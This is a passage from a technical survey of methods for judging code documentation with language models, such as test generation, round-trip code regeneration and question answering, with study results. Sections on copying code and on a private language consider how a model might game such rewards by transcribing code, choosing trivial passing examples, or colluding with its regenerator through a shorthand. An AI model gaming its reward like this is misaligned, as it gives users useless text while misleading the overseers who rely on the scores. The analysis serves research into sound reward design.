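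The next table gives results for the 71 pairs, with GPT-4.1-mini doing the writing. The last column is the share of correctly reported methods for which the report disappeared after the developers fixed the documentation.

| Version | True reports | False reports | Precision | Recall | Cleared after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any failing test counts | 41 | 27 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 54% |
| Test must also pass on the new code | 17 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 88% |
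| Full CASCADE | 15 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 87% |

The last column matters for training because a reward has to rise when the writer corrects a mistake. With raw test failures, nearly half of the corrected docstrings would still have been flagged. The filter mostly solves this, but it also misses about four out of five false docstrings. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a tool that interrupts developers. A reward might work better with a looser filter, since the model learns little about errors that the reward misses.

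Asking the same model directly whether documentation and code agreed gave a precision of 0.53 to 0.59, depending on the question's wording and the amount of context. This is hardly better than guessing on a balanced set. CASCADE's precision also drops when errors are rarer, to 0.39 with nine consistent methods for every inconsistent one, although none of the other approaches does better.

The tests and the regenerated code can share a mistake, even though they look like independent evidence. Kiecker and colleagues traced the two false reports to vague documentation that led to the same wrong assumption in both. The filter can also discard a valid failure. A test that calls `fetch` with `backoff=2` raises a `TypeError` on both the original and the regenerated code, because both have the original signature, so CASCADE would classify the test as faulty. In Java, such a test wouldn't compile.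 The static check from earlier catches this error with far less effort.

CASCADE also found mistakes in projects where nobody had reported one. In the nine projects with published counts, it produced 30 confirmed inconsistencies and 44 false reports, mostly using an older model. The researchers reported the 13 most serious, and 10 have been fixed. Three of its findings show how differently the blame can fall:

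- In Apache Commons Lang, the documentation for `startsWithAny` said that the method ignored case. It doesn't, and the developers corrected the documentation.
- In Bogus, a C# library that generates fake data, a method promised random numbers across the full range of a type but crashed near the top of the range. The documentation was right and the code was wrong.
- In RustQuant, a finance library, `set_value` returns the difference between the old and new values. The tests expected the new value, as is usual for such a method. The documentation had merely left the return value out.

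A faithfulness reward would still penalise the text in the second case. The third is really a fault of completeness.

### METAMON: recording the behaviour first

*METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) works in the opposite direction. The test generator EvoSuite runs a Java method on various inputs and records the results as assertions, the lines in a test that state an expected value. A language model then compares each assertion with the documentation and labels it correct, incorrect or undecidable.

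In one example, a version of `getPackageName` had a planted bug that dropped the first letter of the result. EvoSuite generated an assertion that the input "line.separator" gives "ine". According to the documentation, the method should return the package name, which is "line", so the model should label the assertion incorrect.

A recorded test accurately captures what the code did, but the model may misread the documentation. To check for this, METAMON also shows the model the opposite assertion, that the result is *not* "ine". A model that understood the documentation would reverse its answer. METAMON queries the model five times with each version and combines the ten answers into a score from −1 to 1, where a negative score suggests an inconsistency.

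The evaluation used 9,482 pairs of tests and documentation from five Defects4J projects. Half of the tests recorded behaviour that the researchers had altered by planting small changes in the code. Treating every negative score as an inconsistency gave a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.48. A stricter cut-off of −0.4 raised precision to 0.93 but lowered recall to 0.20. Without the opposite assertion, negative scores were no better than guesses. The "undecidable" label also helped. Most pairs ended with a score of exactly zero.

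These figures depend on the even split. At the looser cut-off, METAMON wrongly flagged about 18% of the correct tests, so precision would fall to roughly 0.22 if only one test in ten were wrong. However, Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and many of its mistakes were basic. Of the 21 inconsistent pairs that METAMON approved with the highest confidence, 16 came from poor reasoning, such as concluding that 1/2 is less than 1/3. GPT-4 did better on those cases.

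METAMON discards assertions that expect an exception, since they have no clear opposite. For `fetch`, this would remove both situations tested earlier, because the code raises `TimeoutError` in each. A recorded test with `retries=0` could still show that claim 2 is wrong. The docstring implies that `fetch` makes one attempt in this case and returns the response if it succeeds, but the code returns `None` without calling the server.

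### How well current models write such tests

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1-mini are well behind the best models of 2026. In the more recent *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and asked agents to expose them, with the documentation as the only statement of correct behaviour. Here the documentation is right and the code is wrong, but testing documentation takes the same skill.

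The agents wrote property-based tests, which state a general rule and let a program search random inputs for a violation. For claim 2, the rule could be that `fetch(url, retries=n)` returns the response if the first *n* calls time out and the next would succeed. The code breaks this rule for every *n*, including zero.

When told to write such tests, the models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%. When told only to write a failing test, it found 39.3%, mainly because it stopped after the first bug. A document-testing prompt should therefore require a test for every claim. Otherwise, a docstring with three errors could score the same as a docstring with one.

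The instructions also changed the kind of mistake. Under the open-ended prompt, 59% of sampled failures involved a wrong expected value, which can penalise an accurate docstring. Under the detailed prompt, most failures came from searching the wrong inputs, which lets a false docstring pass.

These scores may be too high because, according to *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026), the documentation supplied with the benchmark sometimes states the bugs outright. Precision is also harder to judge in real code. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), by Maaz and colleagues, describes an agent that finds claimed properties of a Python package, tests them and reports violations. Jing and colleagues note that 56% of the agent's reports across 100 packages were valid.

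Training could improve the model that writes the tests. *ExecCritic* (2026) rewards a model for writing tests that pass on correct bug fixes and fail on incorrect ones. The model gets no reward for a test unless it also fails on the original faulty code and passes on a reference fix. The same scheme could work for documentation if the training data paired false docstrings with corrected ones, as Kiecker and colleagues' dataset does.

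Such a reward also needs care. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that passing on a reference is meaningful only if the reference is right and the test ignores incidental behaviour. A test that checks whether `fetch` waits one second and then two would pass on the real code, but the docstring doesn't mention the waits, so the pass wouldn't show whether the docstring's claims are true.

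### Examples that run

Some documentation already contains tests, called doctests. A doctest is an example call with its expected output, which a testing tool can find and run. Nierstrasz, Chiş and Gîrba (2024) argue in *Example-driven development* that ordinary text easily goes out of date because it has no causal connection to the code. A tested example has that connection. *Forward Modeling of Large-Scale Structure* (2016) explains that in Halotools, an astronomy library, a change to a function's interface makes any outdated example fail, and developers have to resolve the failure before they merge the change.

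Doctests avoid one source of doubt, because no model has to translate the text into a test. But they check only the examples, not the surrounding prose. *OxyMake* (2026), which describes a workflow tool written in Rust, reports 63 documentation tests that run with every build, and acknowledges that they limit outdated documentation but don't eliminate it.

An example can also be true and misleading:

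```python
>>> fetch("http://example.test", retries=0) is None
True
```

This example passes without a network connection and appears to support claim 5. A model rewarded for passing examples could easily learn to choose ones like this, or ones too trivial to fail.

Whether an example runs is a separate question from whether it shows anything relevant. *Combining Contexts from Multiple Sources for Documentation-Specific Code Example Generation* (2023) tested Codex, an early code model, on writing examples for 40 methods. 29 of the examples ran without errors, and 33 showed how to use the intended method. A reward would need to depend on both, and also on whether the example illustrates something the reader might get wrong.

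### Where testing stops

**Side effects.** Some functions send messages, delete files or place orders, so a test that calls them can do damage. Stand-ins such as the fake `_get` prevent this, but they replace part of what the documentation describes. A test can confirm that `fetch` passes `timeout=10.0` to the stand-in, but not that the timeout is measured in seconds.

A test needs the right library versions, data files and settings. Kiecker and colleagues couldn't use 36 of their 107 inconsistent methods because they couldn't get the old projects to run. Liu and colleagues didn't set up a working environment for each DoGBench project, so they judge the commands and examples in an edit from the available evidence instead of running them all.

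**Untestable claims.** Testing `fetch` cannot show whether callers should use it only for idempotent requests. Kang and colleagues found a similar case in a comment that said a method accepted every compression format in a list. The human comment limited the method to four formats, but neither the method nor its class showed this restriction.

Tests with weak coverage can miss false claims, because a passing test shows only that a claim holds for the inputs tried. If `fetch` has `retries=3` and only the first call times out, it returns a response, as the docstring says it should, so the test passes even though claim 2 is false. Vague docstrings benefit most. A test is unlikely to contradict "Fetches the URL with retry support", so that docstring could score better than a detailed one with one mistake.

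Every draft makes its own claims and needs its own tests. With 16 drafts per function, CASCADE would need about 134 tests on average, plus the model calls to write them, repair them and regenerate the code. METAMON could record a function's behaviour once and reuse the tests for every draft, but it would still need 160 model calls for each assertion. Drafts of the same function repeat many of the same claims, so a program could reduce the number of tests and model calls by grouping equivalent claims and testing each group once. This would also give the same claim the same verdict in every draft.

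## Rebuilding the code from its documentation

CASCADE regenerates a method from its documentation to check whether a failing test deserves attention. Regenerated code can also be used to score the documentation directly. In a round trip, a model describes a piece of code, a program removes the code, and a model rewrites it from the description. The description scores higher the more closely the new code matches the original. This requires neither a human-written reference docstring nor a model to split the text into claims.

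Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, used this idea to compare coding models without paying people to write test problems. They define the round-trip correctness of a piece of code $x$ as

$$\text{RTC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(x)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim M^{-1}(y)}\big[\text{sim}(\hat{x}, x)\big]\Big]$$

Here $M$ is the model that writes a description $y$, $M^{-1}$ is the model that writes new code $\hat{x}$ from it (the regenerator), and sim measures how well the new code matches the original. The two expectations are averages over possible descriptions and possible reconstructions. Allamanis and colleagues approximated them with three descriptions of each piece of code and one reconstruction from each description. Scoring a single docstring requires only the inner average, because $y$ is fixed.

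In their main experiments, sim was 1 if the new code passed the tests and 0 otherwise. They collected 5,961 short stretches of code from 58 Python projects. To get these, they discarded about 40% of the stretches they sampled, because deleting those stretches changed no test result, so even a blank description could have scored 1.

### One score for truth and completeness

A regenerator given the original `fetch` docstring would probably write the same faulty loop as in the CASCADE example, and a test that simulates timeouts would fail. If the false claims were deleted, the regenerator would have to guess whether the last timeout reaches the caller and how long the function waits between attempts, and the tests could fail again if it guessed wrong. The shortened docstring would pass document testing, because that method tests only the claims in the text.

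However, a low score doesn't show what went wrong. Allamanis and colleagues give an example from more-itertools, a Python library, in which Gemini Pro wrote three descriptions of a few lines that remove old items from a count. One left out the condition that the window of recent items must be full, and another was wrong about which item the code selects. Both earned zero, and only the third, which was correct, led to code that passed, so the overall score was 1/3.

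A false statement lowers the score only if the regenerator follows it. The signature of `fetch` has no `backoff`, so a regenerator might ignore the docstring's entry for it and still write correct code. The advice about idempotent requests doesn't affect the code, so the round trip gives the writer no reason to include it or get it right.

The result also depends on how the rebuilt code is compared with the original. Tests measure behaviour, but a test suite in which `_get` always succeeds would accept a version of `fetch` that returns `None` on failure. A similarity measure needs no working environment, but it would rate `range(retries + 1)` and `range(retries)` as almost identical, and could rate a correct version with a `while` loop as quite different. A model judge can in principle avoid both problems, but it may misread the code.

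### Documentary: revising until the code comes back

Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026), in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, use the round trip to define a property of docstrings. Documentation $d$ is equivalent to code $c$, for a given language model and surrounding context, if the model can generate $c$ from $d$ and the context. A docstring can therefore be equivalent to its code for one model but not for another.

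Their system, Documentary, tries to produce such docstrings for Python functions:

1. The model writes the function body from the signature, the current docstring and the rest of the file. On the first pass, it uses the developer's docstring if there is one.
2. The same model compares the new body with the original and answers "equivalent" or "different". If it finds them equivalent, Documentary returns the docstring.
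3. Otherwise, the model explains the differences, corrects the parts of the docstring that caused them, and adds whatever was missing.
4. The loop repeats up to five times. If it still hasn't succeeded, the model removes statements that match nothing in the code and makes one last attempt.

The comparison prompt includes an instruction to ignore "all implicit errors and exceptions". Eghbali and colleagues added it because the model lacks information about which inputs are valid and might flag a crash on an input that nobody would use. The instruction is reasonable for that purpose, but in `fetch` a refused connection reaches the caller without any line raising it, so a judge could overlook a version that handles refused connections differently.

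Documentary was tested on 238 functions from 12 projects, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model. The model generated a function body from each finished docstring, and the project's tests checked whether that body behaved like the original. Documentary succeeded for 53.4% of the functions, compared with 34.0% for a single request to write a docstring. Success was less common for longer functions.

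The judge was much more lenient than the tests. Only 66.4% of the docstrings it accepted led to code that passed, so about a third of its approvals were wrong by this standard. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because the researchers seem to have generated a new body for the tests, and a docstring that produced correct code once can produce something else the next time. The paper later gives a precision of 88.9%, apparently for the same quantity, without explaining the difference. With either figure, a training reward that relied on this judge would give full credit to a fair number of docstrings that don't deserve it.

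### Whether equivalent docstrings help anyone

Eghbali and colleagues next tested whether the docstrings were useful for a task other than rebuilding the function. They gave the model a function's signature, its docstring and a test with the expected values removed, and asked it to fill in those values. The dataset had 480 values in 253 tests, after they excluded tests that the model couldn't complete even when given the code.

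| Docstring given to the model | Values predicted correctly | Tests with every value correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3% | 41.5% |
| Written in a single step | 70.2% | 54.9% |
| Documentary | 74.2% | 60.5% |

The paper's abstract describes the gain as 12.8–24.5% higher accuracy, but this range matches neither the differences nor the ratios in the results. The gain over the original docstrings is 15.9 percentage points for single values and 19.0 for whole tests. Most of it comes from having a model write the docstring, and the loop adds 4.0 and 5.6 points respectively.

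They also recruited 11 people to read and modify functions from five popular projects. Each participant did three tasks with the original docstring and three with Documentary's. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated Documentary's docstrings more helpful for understanding the code (3.76 against 2.58) and for modifying it (2.85 against 2.15). The evidence for the second difference is weaker, because its p-value was 0.0425 and it was one of seven comparisons. The average time per task was 6.48 minutes with both kinds of docstring. The researchers chose changes that tests could check, but they don't report how many of the participants' changes were correct, so it's unclear whether people worked any better with Documentary's docstrings.

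One docstring that Documentary accepted contains a claim that the function doesn't support. The function, from a coding tool called OpenHands, reads a list of permitted websites from an environment variable and passes an empty tuple to its parent class if the variable isn't set. The docstring describes this correctly, then adds the unsupported claim that the empty tuple means "allowing all origins". The class name, `LocalhostCORSMiddleware`, suggests a much narrower rule. A developer who believed the docstring could misjudge who has access to the server. The round trip can't catch the claim because it doesn't change the regenerated code. A judge that checked each claim could at least have marked it as unsupported.

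### BatCoder: the round trip as a reward

Documentary revises text without changing the model, whereas *BatCoder* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the round trip to train the model. The same model describes a function and then regenerates it from the description. Training requires only code, without human-written documentation.

For each function $c$, the model writes $K = 8$ descriptions and regenerates the function once from each valid one. If $c'$ is the regenerated code, the rewards are

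$$R_{\text{code}} = S(c, c') \qquad R_{\text{doc}} = S(c, c') \times F$$

$S$ is a similarity score from 0 to 1, based on a graph of how the statements in each program depend on one another. $F$ is a format factor:

- $F = 0$ if the description lacks a required part, in which case the model doesn't attempt the reconstruction.
- $F = 0.5$ if there is extra text after the required parts.
- $F = 1$ if the description fits the format exactly.

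If the similarity is 0.8, for example, a clean description gets a reward of 0.8 and one with trailing text gets 0.4. The factor penalizes only trailing text, so padding inside the description isn't penalized. Because the regenerator makes only one attempt per description, a lucky or unlucky attempt affects the writer's reward.

The prompt asks for a "code generation instruction", which goes beyond a docstring and must include a description, example calls and the function's definition line. No program runs the examples, so they can be false as long as they don't mislead the regenerator.

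Xu and colleagues tested which parts of the training mattered with a 3-billion-parameter model on programming problems in Ruby:

| Training | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Reward for regenerating code only | 1.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on descriptions by the untrained model | 6.2% |
| Full BatCoder | 10.6% |

Training the description step clearly affected the final score. But the score is for writing Ruby, so the difference between 10.6 and 1.9 does not measure an improvement in documentation.

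The starting score of exactly zero in Ruby is also odd, because the same model solved 33.8% of the problems in Go and 73.8% of a well-known set in Python. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model had seen little Ruby. It may instead have known some Ruby but answered in the wrong format. BatCoder's training would help correct the format, since each description ends at the definition line and the model has to continue from there.

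The only direct evidence about documentation quality is one example, a Ruby helper that visits a login page, fills in an email address and password, and clicks a button. The untrained model described the helper only in general terms, while the trained model listed the steps. The trained model's longer description is more informative, but it is also close to a line-by-line account of the code, as one would expect a reconstruction reward to encourage.

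### Rebuilding a whole repository

*Beyond Lexical Similarity* (2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, applies the round trip to documentation for entire repositories. It regenerates code from the documentation and scores the result with the project's unit tests. Its evaluation of several popular open source documentation agents gave different results from both text-overlap metrics and metrics that need no reference. This makes it a distinct measure, but showing that it's a better one would require comparing its scores with how well readers do with the documentation.

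Bae and colleagues used a similar method to evaluate MemDocAgent on 564 functions with human-written docstrings. They removed each function's body, had two other models rewrite it from the signature and documentation, and ran the tests on the resulting code. Generated documentation sometimes scored higher than the human docstrings, which Bae and colleagues attribute to human docstrings being meant as short summaries.

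Regenerating several functions at once creates a further difficulty, because an error in one can make another fail its tests. Suppose a model rebuilds both `_get` and `fetch`, and the new `_get` returns `None` after a timeout instead of raising `TimeoutError`. Then `fetch` never retries, and its tests fail even if its own docstring is perfect. *Escaping Whack-a-Mole* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that improving the documentation of one function often broke the functions that called it.

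Like DocAgent, DocSearch documents `_get` before `fetch`, but it also rejects any revision that breaks something that worked before. With GPT-4o, 90.7% of the functions and classes it documented were regenerated correctly, compared with 58.1% for the best simpler method. On a smaller set, dropping the ordering rule lowered the result to 72.2%. A training reward can mostly avoid the problem by regenerating one function at a time and keeping the real code for the rest.

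### A perfect score for copying the code

Here is a description of `fetch` that a round trip would reward:

> For attempt from 0 to retries - 1: return _get(url, timeout=timeout); on TimeoutError, re-raise if attempt is retries - 1, else sleep 2 ** attempt seconds.

Any competent model can rebuild the original function from this documentation, so it scores 1. But it saves a caller almost no work, because they still have to trace the loop to find out how many attempts the function makes or what happens if every attempt fails.

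A model that ignores its instructions and copies the code gets a perfect score, and Allamanis and colleagues warn that this "can arise naturally" if the score becomes a training objective. None of these studies reports a model that learned to copy code outright, but some published examples show a milder form of it. BatCoder's login description lists the function's steps in order, and Documentary's docstring for the OpenHands function mentions splitting a string at commas and stripping the spaces. These are only two examples, and a reader might want some of those details.

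The strongest evidence against the worry comes from DocSearch, which optimised documentation only for how well a model could regenerate the code from it. Five people with computer science backgrounds rated 30 descriptions before and after optimisation, without knowing which was which. Average ratings out of 5 rose from 2.88 to 4.42 for clarity, from 3.58 to 4.50 for correctness, and from 2.40 to 4.43 for helpfulness.

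The optimised text also helped GPT-4o write the same functions in Java. With only the documentation, it solved 68.7% of them, compared with 41.4% when it translated directly from the Python source. This suggests that the documentation did more than restate the Python line by line, since a restatement should have been no more useful than the source.

These results show that optimising for reconstruction can improve weak documentation. They are weaker evidence about prolonged training, because DocSearch tried about 15 to 25 versions of the documentation per module and never changed the model's weights. The raters also saw only descriptions that had changed substantially, and none of their five criteria covered unnecessary length.

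Limiting the length makes transcription harder. Allamanis and colleagues allowed 128 characters per description, partly so that wordier models wouldn't have an advantage. The transcription of `fetch` above has 155 characters and wouldn't fit. This one does, and it's more useful:

> Call _get up to `retries` times, doubling a 1 s wait after each timeout; re-raise the last TimeoutError.

Documentary's limit is much looser. By default, a docstring can have as many lines as the function it describes, enough to paraphrase every line. A strict limit of 128 characters, however, is too short to cover a complicated function. Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, found that files with denser descriptions were regenerated much more accurately, so the method somewhat favours longer text.

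### Answers that leak from the context

Other code in the same file can reveal what a function does. If a caller of `fetch` has an `except TimeoutError` clause, the regenerator can infer that the last timeout propagates to the caller, even if the docstring omits or misstates this.

This effect is well demonstrated. Allamanis and colleagues measured it by replacing the description with the comment "TODO: Implement." and running the regeneration again. They call the difference between the two scores the forward lift. The middle column below follows from their published scores and lifts for a set of short Python problems:

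| Model | With its description | With the blank comment | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano 2 | 18.9% | 15.2% | 3.7 points |
| StarCoder2 15B | 31.7% | 11.0% | 20.7 points |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 34.8% | 15.2% | 19.6 points |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 40.2% | 9.8% | 30.4 points |

Gemini Nano 2 would have gotten about four-fifths of its score without writing anything useful. The lowest-scoring model in the study, a version of PaLM 2, had a lift of −0.2 points, so its descriptions didn't help.

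Documentary is vulnerable to the same problem because its regenerator is given the whole file except the function itself. Just over half of its test functions had no docstring, and for those the loop starts with an empty one. If the model can regenerate the body from the rest of the file, the published algorithm stops and returns the empty docstring as equivalent, because the definition requires only that the docstring and the context be enough together.

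Subtracting the blank score is a good correction when comparing models or projects. It does little for training methods that compare docstring drafts for the same function, because all the drafts have the same blank score and their order doesn't change. The blank score is more useful for choosing training examples. If the regenerator succeeds with a blank comment every time, accurate and empty docstrings will tend to score alike, and training on that function will probably improve the writer very little.

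### Gaps that the regenerator fills by guessing

Even without helpful context, a model can fill gaps in the documentation with common coding patterns. "Fetches the URL with retry support" omits nearly everything about `fetch`, but a strong model has seen thousands of retry loops and might well choose waits of one and two seconds and re-raise the last error. The docstring would then get credit for information it doesn't contain. A human reader who has less experience, or who needs to be sure, couldn't rely on such guesses.

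The table above doesn't support the idea that stronger regenerators hide more omissions because they guess better. DeepSeek-Coder scored highest with descriptions and lowest without them. But these models date from 2023 and early 2024, and today's are far better at writing code, so guessing could hide more omissions now. None of these studies measures this with current models.

In these studies, the choice of regenerator changed the score. Eghbali and colleagues gave the docstrings that Documentary had accepted to two models that hadn't written them. GPT-5 nano produced equivalent code for 89.6% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 74.7%. In Arman and Molybog's benchmark, two other models scored zero on every file because they imported things that didn't exist, an error unrelated to the descriptions. Every docstring looks bad if the regenerator is too weak, and vague ones might look good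 if it is too strong.

If a function comes from a popular public project, a model may guess its code by recalling it from training data after reading only the function's name. Arman and Molybog looked for verbatim copying in their benchmark and found none. But the model recognised the source of some widely copied files outside the benchmark and refused to write them out. Testing on private or very recent code reduces the risk of recall.

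### A private language between writer and regenerator

When the writer and the regenerator train together, they could learn meanings that other readers don't know. For example, the writer might learn to write "standard retry" for this exact loop, with its doubling waits and final `raise`, while the regenerator learns to turn the phrase back into the loop. The score would then rise even as the docstring became less informative to everyone else.

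BatCoder's design could allow a private language to develop. The same model writes the documentation and regenerates the code, and it is rewarded in both roles when it recovers the original code. Xu and colleagues also removed the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, because it restricted training too much. They report no sign of a private language, and there is some indirect evidence against an extreme one. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved slightly more Python problems from human-written descriptions than before (83.5% against 81.7%), so it could still understand ordinary English when generating code. This is little evidence of whether it still wrote ordinary English when documenting code.

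Documentary's docstrings worked with other models, but its writer had no training that could have produced a private shorthand between writer and regenerator. The obvious test for BatCoder is to give descriptions written before and after training to a model from another family that wasn't involved in the training. If scores rose much more for BatCoder's own regenerator than for the outside model, the writer would have learned something that only BatCoder's own regenerator can use. Xu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

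## Completeness, length and facts the code does not contain

Documentation scores better on a round trip if it contains what the regenerator needs, including the order of the steps. A caller of `fetch` needs less detail about the loop, but also needs some facts that aren't in it, such as which requests are safe to repeat. To measure completeness, an evaluator first needs a list of what the reader should learn. The score is the share of that list that the docstring states, so it depends heavily on what the list includes.

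### Three ways to get the list

The simplest list comes from the docstring format. DocAgent's checker, for example, determines which sections a function needs and counts how many are present. *CIDRe* (Dziuba and Malykh, 2025) counts individual entries. Its version for Java and C# gives one point for naming each parameter or exception, another for describing it, and one each for the return value and the overall description.

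By that count, a docstring for `fetch` can score ten points: six for the three parameters, two for the `TimeoutError`, one for the return value and one for the summary. The original docstring scores six. It loses two points for `url` and two for the exception, but none for its false statements about `retries` and `None`.

A model can also extract the list from the code. *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (2026) describes BFinder, a tool that does this to find gaps in test suites. A language model reads a Java method's signature, body and documentation comment, then lists the behaviours a developer would reasonably expect, usually in one sentence each. The same list could serve as a checklist for documentation, but the model shouldn't be given the docstring under review, because a docstring that omits the waits might lead to a checklist that omits them too. The tests that Lee and colleagues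 record for METAMON are another source of checklist items, since an assertion that the documentation neither supports nor contradicts points to behaviour the documentation leaves out.

Code contains far more facts than a reader needs. For example, `fetch` counts its attempts from zero and calculates each wait as a power of two. A checklist of every such fact extracted from the code would again favour a line-by-line paraphrase.

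Questions start from the reader instead. Someone about to call `fetch` might ask:

- How many requests can `retries=3` send?
- Which errors do I have to catch?
- How long could the call take?
- Can I use it to place an order?

The third question has a useful answer that no single section would contain. With the default settings, three attempts of 10 seconds and waits of one and two seconds add up to 33 seconds. Given the body of `_get`, the code answers the first three questions but not the fourth. But good questions are hard to write, and DoGBench abandoned this approach partly because its questions were often too broad.

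### Scoring documentation by the questions it answers

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development*, take their questions from project histories. Their benchmark, SWD-Bench, starts from about 177,400 pull requests (proposed changes) in 12 popular Python projects and keeps 4,170 that contributed features. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4 writes a description of what the feature consists of, why developers wanted it and how it works. Another model then uses passages retrieved from the documentation to do three tasks:

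1. Decide whether this version of the project has the feature.
2. Name the files that implement it.
3. Fill in details that the researchers have blanked out of the description, about seven per feature.

Despite the paper's title, no model builds a feature. The tasks imitate what a developer would look up before building one.

The table shows results on a sample of 480 features, averaged over two answering models (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Where the models had documentation, the results are also averaged over three amounts of retrieved text. Guessing would score 50 in the first column.

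| Material available to the model | Feature present (balanced accuracy) | Files (F1) | Details (exact matches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 30.3 | 18.4 |
| DeepWiki | 54.1 | 47.8 | 24.4 |
| Human-written documentation | 57.6 | 64.3 | 26.2 |
| RepoAgent | 64.9 | 68.3 | 28.1 |
| RepoAgent and source code | 71.6 | 76.8 | 28.8 |

Documentation helped most with finding files and much less with the details. Part of the file-finding gain may come from the file path attached to every retrieved passage rather than from the prose. Exact matching gives no credit for a correct answer in other words, but accepting answers with 80% similar spelling raised the best average only from 28.8 to 32.4.

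One example shows why Wang and colleagues prefer questions to a judge's overall rating. A judge without knowledge of the repository gave 5 out of 5 to each of two pieces of documentation for a feature in Pylint, a Python linter. The answering model filled in all four blanks correctly when given one piece, but none when given the other.

The table has no row for source code alone, so it can't show what documentation adds for a reader who already has the code. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Code-QA-Bench*. They removed the docstrings, comments and documentation files from ten Python projects and had four models answer questions with and without the removed text.

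On 528 questions answerable from the code, documentation raised the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 questions written from the documentation, it raised the score from 0.860 to 0.931. For every model, completeness improved more than accuracy or specificity.

The reference answers to those 100 questions came from the documentation alone. If the documentation was wrong, a model that repeated the mistake would have scored well. A single model did all the judging, without human validation. The experiment is good evidence that agents find and use the information in documentation, but weaker evidence that they are better informed as a result.

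### Whether length matters

Arman and Molybog tested the effects of length and content separately with a simple lookup task. A model had to return five settings whose values appeared only in a written description. When the description gave one, three or five of the values, the model got exactly that many right. With all five values present, all three models tested, including one with only 4 billion parameters, succeeded in eight out of eight attempts whether the description had 38 words or 664.

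A harder version had 28 settings, some with confusingly similar names such as `max_retries` and `connection_max_retries`. The short description led to perfect scores and the long one to zero, but the long one had explained the settings without giving their exact names. Once the researchers added the names, scattered through filler, it worked as well as the short one, which suggests that the missing names caused the failures rather than the length.

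This experiment couldn't have detected a small disadvantage of length, because both texts got the maximum score. It also didn't test human readers, who would have to read 17 times as much to learn the same five values.

The same paper measures density, the length of a description relative to its code:

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{tokens in the description}}{\text{tokens in the code}}$$

Gemini 3.5 Flash described eleven files from SymPy, a mathematics library, and then rebuilt each file from its description. Across the eleven files, density had a correlation of 0.88 with fidelity, the share of the original tests that the rebuilt file passed.

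This is compatible with the lookup result because the experiments varied different things. In the lookup task, the number of words changed while the facts stayed the same. Among the SymPy files, a low density usually meant that a summary of a long file had left facts out. Extra words help if they supply missing facts, but the lookup models gained nothing from words that added no facts.

The correlation between density and fidelity is weak evidence that density itself matters, partly because longer files tended to have lower density and are probably harder to rebuild anyway. The shortest file, with 48 lines, had a density of 1.57 and perfect fidelity, while the longest, with 2,470 lines, had a density of 0.22 and a fidelity of zero. In the published figures, density has a correlation of −0.92 with the logarithm of file length, and adjusting for that logarithm lowers the correlation between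 density and fidelity from 0.88 to about 0.7. All eleven files also come from one project, and two appear to be versions of the same file. Four scored zero on every run, mostly because one syntax error or bad import prevented any test from running.

Arman and Molybog also used fidelity to improve the prompt for writing descriptions. Their automated search maximised

$$J = \text{mean fidelity} - 0.1 \times \frac{\text{mean number of words}}{300}$$

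so 300 extra words were worthwhile only if they raised fidelity by more than 0.1. The search first reached a fidelity of 1.0 on its three training files and then shortened the descriptions. On two other files, fidelity rose from 0.5 to 1.0. Five files are too few to show how well this generalises.

### Measuring padding

Density is easy to calculate but a poor measure of verbosity. A three-line function that deletes a customer's data may need a ten-line warning. Adding claim 6, the advice about idempotent requests, increases the density of the `fetch` docstring, but that claim may be the one a caller most needs.

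Dividing the number of words by the number of needed facts works better. In the lookup task, the short description used about 8 words per fact and the long one 133. This measure depends on the same checklist as completeness, so a useful sentence about something missing from the list would count as padding.

Repetition is a narrower criterion. A judge can check whether each sentence follows from the signature or from another sentence. An entry such as "timeout: The timeout" fails because it only repeats the parameter's name. But some repetition is deliberate. The `fetch` docstring mentions the returned response in its summary and again under "Returns" because readers often go directly to one or the other.

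An evaluator could also delete one sentence at a time and check whether the docstring still answers the same questions. If two sentences state the same fact, deleting both would lose it even though either one is redundant, so the evaluator has to repeat the check after each deletion.

Human ratings measure verbosity most directly, but the study of Java and Python summaries found that raters agree less about conciseness than about coverage. Researchers still debate what makes a comment good, and a review cited in *AI-Mediated Code Comment Improvement* (2025) listed 21 quality attributes for comments. Vague instructions make verbosity even harder to judge. DoGBench's judge flagged more than twice as many edits for low-information prose once it had specific patterns to look for.

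Researchers disagree on whether longer comments are better. Dziuba and Malykh count length as a merit. In their 840 labelled comments, the good ones averaged 470 characters and the bad ones 343, and removing length from their classifier lowered its F1 score from 0.994 to 0.945. *CritiQ* (2025), which derives criteria from human preferences, includes an instruction to prefer concise comments with useful context over verbose ones. It also advises against penalising self-explanatory code for having no comments.

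Both could be right about the text they examined. The good comments in the CIDRe data were also more complete, so some of their extra length came from entries that the bad ones lacked. A model trained with a reward for length could add words without adding entries. The CIDRe data is entirely in Russian, and average lengths may differ in other languages.

### When the reader already has the code

Arman and Molybog mainly asked whether good descriptions help agents resolve issues, which are reported bugs or requested features. They first hid the source file and asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to write a complete, corrected version. With only the issue text, the model's files passed an average of 8% of the tests. A description from the original prompt raised this to 21%, and one from the optimised prompt raised it to 71%.

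The gain is large, but it comes from the same eleven SymPy files, with three attempts at each. The optimised description gave the best result for nine of them (the paper reports ten). For two long files, only about a tenth of the tests passed even with that description.

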